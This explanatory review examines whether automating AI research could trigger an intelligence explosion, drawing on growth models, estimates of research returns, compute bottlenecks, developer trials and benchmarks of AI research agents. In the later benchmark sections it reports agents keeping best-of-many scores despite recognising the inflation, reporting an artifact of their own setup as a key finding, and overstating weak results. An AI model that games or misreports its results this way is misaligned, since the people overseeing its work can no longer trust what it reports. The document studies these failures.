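Progress could get around this limit if each round brought a larger gain, or if developers improved AI between training runs with better tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Some of these improvement loops take seconds. Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, though this is his judgement and not a result of the mathematics.

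Some work within a round also has to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers who want to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. The standard equation implies that enough engineers could, since it lets enough effort produce any growth rate even when λ is below 1.

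Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once, which rises as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises more slowly still, automation may only raise growth to a higher steady rate. An *r* above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than the ceiling has, so past data may not reveal where the ceiling is.

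### Tasks that resist automation

Most of these models begin on the day AI can do all of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition that also applies before then. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, *r*
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent
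- the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient

If AI does all the research and the last two numbers are both 1, this is the familiar condition that *r* must exceed 1. But if people still do much of the work, so that 1 percent more capability adds only half a percent to research effort, *r* must exceed 2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. Better AI shrinks the human-only share of tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and gets more done per chip on the tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency.

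Even with unlimited AI labour, if AI can do only a share α of the tasks, research output can rise by at most a factor of

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how easily output on one task can replace output on another, which differs from the elasticity between labour and experiment compute. If tasks can't replace one another at all, a hundredfold speedup again requires AI to do 99 percent of them. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, 83 percent is enough, because extra output on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage on the others. This assumes that people can move freely to the remaining tasks.

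An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the outcome. Without gains in capability, human labour limits progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips spreads the same amount of labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete. He calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, and he attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software. For efficiency, he combines several estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. He compares both with the growth in research staff and gets returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varies the inputs over the ranges in published estimates, both exceed 1 in 49 percent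 of cases.

He warns that the 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases. Naam found that AI completes much longer tasks on benchmarks than in everyday work. This does not necessarily undermine the calculation, which uses only the growth rate of task lengths, but it would if the gap were widening.

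An explosion in Tadepalli's sense might also be hard to notice. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually speeds progress up by only about 5 percent, so a hundredfold acceleration would take about 95 doublings.

The model has two important gaps. Leaving out experiment compute makes an explosion look easier. The model also counts superhuman research judgement only as greater efficiency on a task, so it can't represent how Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the largest speedups to happen, and this makes an explosion look harder.

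### Better chips and more factories

Even if software alone can't sustain acceleration, AI could help supply more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips using robots. The figures below are their rough estimates.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
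|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 using energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Chip production has the highest estimated odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. Historical data also suggest that chip research has produced large gains. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90 percent with all three loops running, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In one of their scenarios, a software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and a slower one that depends on new chips and factories follows later.

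More chips also raise the cap on research effort. At σ = 0.5 and with equal weights, unlimited labour only doubles research effort, but it would raise effort a hundredfold if experiment compute also grew fiftyfold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put recent growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, experiment compute would take a little under three years to grow fiftyfold. The full benefit would follow only if useful experiments didn't come to require more compute in the meantime.

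*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the links between different fields of research. In the model, progress in one field raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This can happen even when the software feedback loop alone is too weak to cause it.

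In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all of software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Ord's point about delays suggests reading the date loosely, because factories take years to build and the equations must stop holding before growth becomes infinite. The simulation is better evidence that modest automation in other sectors could strengthen the software loop than it is for any particular outcome in year six.

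### What the models need from measurement

The same growth equation can produce either a hundredfold acceleration after 13 doublings or a steady slowdown, depending on two exponents that nobody has measured precisely. The cap on research effort is even more sensitive to σ, rising from 16 to 512 as σ goes from 0.8 to 0.9. An error of 0.1 in estimating σ could therefore change whether a hundredfold speedup is possible in the model.

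The current speed of progress also can't show whether AI self-improvement will accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. But acceleration may not be visible when the number first passes 1, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1, for example if something other than the feedback has made researchers more productive.

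Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth that reaches infinity by a finite date without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date if the pattern continued. High returns today are some evidence for an explosion, though weak returns later could end it.

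Several measurements would narrow the possibilities. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs combined. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training runs and for reinforcement learning. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents mostly duplicate work. Past data mix the effect of crowding with the growing difficulty of the research, and a fixed time limit would help separate them.

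## Historical data on the cost of AI progress

Economists have tried to estimate the returns to research, *r*, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, from records of past research. Their estimates fall on both sides of the critical values.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of how much research effort progress takes, and it covers the whole economy. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. If an industry grows at a steady rate while hiring more and more researchers, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues looked at various industries, products and firms, and everywhere they found research effort rising and research productivity falling.

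Their main example is computer chips. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace has grown more than 18-fold. Each researcher's productivity therefore halved roughly every ten years, which is the eighteenfold fall that Thorstad cites.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, so *r* was about 5. That is a very high return, even though the rise in research effort looks like bad news for an intelligence explosion. Ideas got harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved.

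Returns to research are far lower in the economy as a whole. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI's own repeat of the analysis produced about 0.25. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only 25 percent. Because the values differ so much, the general rule that ideas get harder to find is of little use for predicting AI progress until someone measures the returns in software.

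### Returns to research in software

The best records come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating as much, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting *r* is 0.83, slightly below the 1 needed for an explosion, but with a standard error of 0.15, a true value of 1 would not be surprising.

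*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's figures, describes even the chess data as only weak evidence that more effort brings more progress. The paper could not correct for influences in the other direction. For example, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Testing a chess program also takes computing time, so the number of tests depends on chips as well as people.

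For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had a single figure for output, the average rate at which programs became more efficient over several years. It started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, then narrowed the range using that one figure and the number of people publishing relevant papers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later used publication records to make similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

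The table gives Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models and Epoch AI's estimates for the other fields. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, and SAT solvers check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.08 |
| Computer vision | above 1 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
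| Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming | above 1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers | above 1 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the ranges are too wide to be much use. With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency in reinforcement learning takes more than twice as long as the last at the bottom of the range, and 40 percent less time at the top. Forethought draws on several of these estimates for its view that *r* is probably above 1. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best and the central estimate is below 1.

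Counting papers or authors is also a poor way to measure research effort. Most language models use the Transformer design, which includes "residual connections", shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network. These connections came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers alone misses the research behind them. The omission biases *r* only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the counted research, and nobody has good data on whether it did.

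The output figures don't quite measure what the models describe either. A software intelligence explosion requires AI researchers to become cheaper to run, but the computer vision data measure the cost of training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a program needs to learn.

### Dividing the credit between people and chips

The number of AI researchers and the supply of chips have grown together. In a software intelligence explosion, only the researchers would multiply, so it matters how much past progress was due to each.

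Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the effects of compute and staff using data on OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language model training in general became about three times as efficient each year. They guessed that compute took about two-thirds of research spending and assumed that it should therefore get two-thirds of the credit, which follows if companies spend their money where it helps most and markets are competitive.

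Weighted this way, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency did. In natural logarithms,

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

That return assumes that people and chips grow together. If the number of chips is fixed and σ is 1, only labour's third of the return counts, which leaves about 0.32. The same correction lowers the estimates based on publication records from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Only the very top of the range for language models stays above 1. On these figures, AI could still speed up research, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

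The two-thirds figure for compute is a guess, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If researchers accounted for all the progress, the OpenAI figures would give an *r* of about 1.3. For *r* to exceed 1 with fixed chips, compute would have to account for less than about a sixth of the progress. If it contributed that little, a company that spent two-thirds of its research budget on compute would be wasting a lot of money.

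A better reply is Forethought's point that efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the whole 0.96 counts. The loop would then be almost exactly at the threshold, and a small error in any input could change the conclusion. The threefold gain in efficiency also leaves out most improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and counting them would raise *r*.

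The data on OpenAI's staff and chips leave out the ideas its researchers use from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort has grown more slowly in universities. If so, the omission makes *r* look too low.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

A σ below 1 would make fixed chips a harder limit than Ho and Whitfill's correction allows. Epoch AI once wrote that there was "no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". Davidson quotes the remark in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

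Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A laboratory that responds by using far more compute per person can probably replace people with compute quite easily, while one that barely changes the mix needs both.

They fitted both versions of their model to these data:

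- **Raw compute.** If the size of the latest models doesn't matter, σ is 2.58, so researchers can easily stand in for chips.
- **Frontier experiments.** If only experiments close to the size of the latest models count, σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheaper one. But frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If laboratories spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive, they probably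 can't do without it.

So σ depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of frontier runs should not change the estimate. Doing so changes the estimate completely, which counts in favour of the version that accounts for frontier runs.

The second version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

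Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year suggest a very different ratio, with only about a tenth of research and development compute going to the final training runs of released models. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but it could if the factor changed over time. The other data are also rough, since the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

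Even better data would have to be extrapolated a long way. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so research labour would grow roughly ten-thousandfold.

### Algorithms that need scale

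Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text as well as before.

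Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The combined gain over an LSTM, the main design before the Transformer appeared in 2017, was only 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for changes outside these tests, such as better data, brings the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

Training models of different sizes revealed much of the missing progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. Extending the trend gives an estimated advantage of about 77-fold at the compute used for leading models in 2017, and several hundredfold at the compute used in 2023.

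A smaller gain came from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The gain was slight for small models but 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total improvement of 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of it came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

The Transformer's advantage could grow after 2017 without any new invention, because laboratories only had to buy more chips. An economist who credits the whole yearly gain to researchers will therefore overestimate *r*. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example, a series of ever larger models with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The algorithms seem to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary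 Transformers throughout the series.

A shortage of chips could also make good algorithms harder to discover, since an idea that will matter at scale may look ordinary in a small test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) raises this problem for the fast takeoff in AI 2027. According to Josephson, his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute growth may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

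This evidence weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, but by less than the 88 percent might suggest. A laboratory whose stock of chips stopped growing today would still have an enormous number of them. If its AI researchers discovered another algorithm like the Transformer, the laboratory would immediately get the benefit at its present scale. It would miss only the further gains from using the algorithm on more chips.

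The numbers are also uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figures for 2023 rely on extrapolating a trend by several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the trends by 25 percent in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the progress. But researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

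The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Others have estimated that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though such models cost much more to run. The team did not run experiments on data either. Patel and Han have since published a comparison of data and methods, titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

### The September 2026 review

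Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence for policymakers in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Davidson and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress that the data are limited. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

The first judgement relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which do not account for a fixed supply of chips. If compute is a bottleneck, these estimates fall below 1 and diminishing returns stop the acceleration. The two judgements are therefore not fully independent.

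Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could accelerate, assuming full automation, no shortage of compute or data, and software efficiency that initially doubles every 4.5 months. If λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That value of λ is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Whitfill and Wu's model rules out any λ above 1. If *r* stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6. One average growth rate for each field gives some information about the ratio of λ to β but very little about λ itself.

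With the original numbers, the pace of progress would rise from ten to a hundred times today's in under two months, less time than it now takes to train one leading AI model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested this kind of economic model only against growth of a few percent a year.

The true *r* could be higher or lower than the estimates. Past gains that came from growing compute inflate the estimates. But if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, smarter AI adds more to research than a head count measures, and the estimates are too low.

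To get better estimates, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Such reports would replace the guesses behind the two-thirds share for compute and the fixed ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data.

Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle. Other trials could measure how much progress comes from data, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The last question is the hardest to test, because checking an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

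## Controlled tests of AI as a researcher

METR has already run randomised experiments on a simpler question than Ho and Whitfill's, which is whether programmers finish their tasks sooner with AI.

### Programmers with and without AI

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Their tools were Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up. This mismatch is a good reason to be careful with self-reported speedups.

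Those models are now several generations old. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant could believe that AI had slowed the work down at the time, but found this much harder to believe of the models released a few months later.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

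METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for work of their own choosing. The first trial paid $150, so the lower rate may also have put people off. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

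A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9.6 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten together take about 20 percent less time with AI. If the developer keeps the tenth out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4 percent. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises an average speedup of 6 percent to about 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to err on the high side.

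AI agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. A developer who starts an agent on one task and then works on another can't easily say how long the first one took. METR may set the tasks itself in future, or pay more for shorter and more intensive sessions. It could also have each developer use AI for all their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more developers would probably refuse to take part.

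METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, which are small. Someone who takes 18 percent less time works 1.22 times as fast, and under Cotra's square-root formula that speedup in labour makes research only 1.1 times as fast. METR later found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic. The two results are compatible because the trial used older models, missed many of the keenest users and measured work on open-source projects.

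### Research tasks that a computer can score

When AI works alone, nobody can hold back tasks, but someone has to judge the results. The easiest solution is to choose tasks that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many tests of this kind. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems on which agents and human experts compete under time limits. MLE-Bench has 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The paper also cites experiments in which agents beat human experts, for example at improving the training of a model about as capable as GPT-2.

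Newer models keep scoring higher. In July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Fable model had written a GPU kernel, a program that runs directly on the chip, that was 18.71 times as fast as an optimised standard version. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 14.4 times and GPT-5.5 had reached 4.34 times. Clark works at Anthropic, but the figures come from a public benchmark.

A kernel that runs fast in isolation may still be of little use in a larger program. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write such kernels, then inserted them into programs that train small models. In 39 percent of 38 cases, a kernel from their company Weco AI's commercial agent crashed or lost more than half of its speedup. They ran the agent on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, so a stronger model might do better.

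Agents can also check published research on a large scale, at least in economics. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that reruns the data and code behind published articles. It processed 4,452 sets of files and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. In 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times as fast without losing accuracy, and in 923 it added a new analysis that fitted the article's aims. However, a flagged discrepancy does not necessarily affect an article's conclusions, and the system started from the original authors' code. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

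*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to AI research. For twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work, mostly on language models small enough to experiment on cheaply. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test that included choosing hypotheses and recognising dead ends. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and additional GPU credits to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

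The agents did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were close to those of the human authors, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But the agents tested theirs on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the failures recurred.

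Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is noisy too. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But noise is unlikely to explain scores this low from reviewers who had spent months on the same questions.

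Epoch AI's InnovationEval scores AI research by measured performance instead of reviewers' judgments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method, and compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one GPU. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, which was apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after a correction for slower training.

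Both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. The agents' working notes show that they recognised this problem and kept the best scores anyway, so a person would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

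The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most ideas that researchers try presumably fail. Judging how far behind the agents are would require knowing how often a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours finds something as good as SDPO.

Newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. An experienced researcher might have suspected a bug, since the paper had shown that the method works. It's hard to say whether this is a failure of engineering or of judgement, because getting a method to work includes interpreting bad results.

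### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Employees grade the output by the standard they apply to one another's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

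That doesn't mean AI can do 65 percent of the work, since the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so they couldn't return any answer in 22 percent of the runs. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models, which made its conclusion worthless even though the code worked.

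The November round covered six models, including newer versions from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

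If the grading was the same in both rounds, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. The average can also understate progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that job. But Epoch AI doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks only partly resemble the work of a lab like Anthropic.

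The tests support Lambert's doubt that skill at coding brings a researcher's intuition. They are weaker evidence that AI can't speed research up much, because in most of them the agents worked alone. In a laboratory, a researcher can reject the artificial dataset on the first morning and tell the agent to use a real one. That takes a few minutes of the researcher's attention, and the agent still saves days of engineering. The speedup depends on how many such decisions a project needs and how fast people can make them, and none of these tests measured either.

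### An agent that rewrites agents

An intelligence explosion also requires AI to get better at making the next AI. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI tried this on a small scale with a system called AIDE².

The system starts with a research agent, a program that uses a language model to improve some piece of code. The agent edits the code, runs it, looks at the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed budget. A second agent then treats the first agent's own program as the code to improve:

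1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, and proposes a rewrite.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent software.
3. The system grades its solutions on data that it never saw, and averages the results.
4. If the grade beats the best so far, the rewrite becomes the version that the outer agent edits next.

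In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. These improvements came at proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two other complete runs produced two and four improvements.

The commercial agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The inner agent started as a stripped-down version of an older program, so about three-fifths of its gain in score only brought it level with what people had already built, and the rest was new.

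Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Higher is better in every column, but the units differ.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning contests | Weather forecasting | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Version from proposal 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
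| Version from proposal 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Weco's commercial agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The gains carried over to other tasks, even weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks. The final agent also produced fewer kernels that only looked fast. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, although the grading did not reward this. But most of the progress on the outside benchmarks came in the first half of the run. The last two improvements produced clear gains only in programming contests, so the returns may already have been shrinking.

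The rewrites are sensible engineering. The starting version kept refining its best solution, while the final version divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also read a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about fifty times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

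### Did the agent get better at improving?

In the main run, Weco's commercial agent proposed every rewrite but did not itself change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a series of better research agents doesn't by itself show that the process producing them has improved. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in virtual or physical worlds, sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, requiring the changed process to produce a better next improvement than the old process would have.

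Srikanth and colleagues ran such a comparison, which they call an "ignition test". They put the discovered agent (the version from proposal 47) in the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, and the commercial agent in the same role for three more. All six runs started from the same inner agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent in the outer role and 0.782 with the commercial one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent, but with only three runs each, that difference could easily be chance.

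So the experiment doesn't show whether the loop gains speed. The comparison was demanding, since the discovered agent had to beat a product with two years of human work in it. Matching that product is a respectable result for a few days of computing, though it leaves open whether the next version would do any better.

Srikanth and colleagues call the cost of a definitive comparison prohibitive. Proposing a rewrite takes relatively little computing, but grading it requires running the new agent several times on every task. The six runs involved up to 300 rewrites. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take four times as many runs, or about 1,200 rewrites. A frontier laboratory could afford that at this scale, but it would face the same problem with larger models and longer tasks.

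*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding this cost by having agents inspect modifications and combine the compatible ones, without testing performance to decide what to keep. The results from AIDE² suggest that this is risky. Across its three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade beat the current best agent on the scores visible to the agents and failed only on the hidden data. If even visible scores are misleading that often, reading the code is unlikely to be a safe substitute for testing, particularly for models that prefer their own work.

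### The software around a model

AIDE² changed only the software around its language model. This software, often called a harness, decides what the model reads, which attempts it builds on and when it stops. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same.

The same is true of several related systems. In STOP, a 2024 experiment, a program that improves other programs received its own code as input. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round when the program used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains that a later system, Hyperagents, goes further than AIDE² by also making the part that proposes changes editable.

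A new harness is ready as soon as an agent has written it, so AIDE² could try 99 in eight days, whereas changing the weights of a leading model takes a training run of several months. However, harness improvements mainly help a model use the abilities it already has. Better memory and search can stop it from wasting attempts, but they can't easily teach it which research questions are worth asking.

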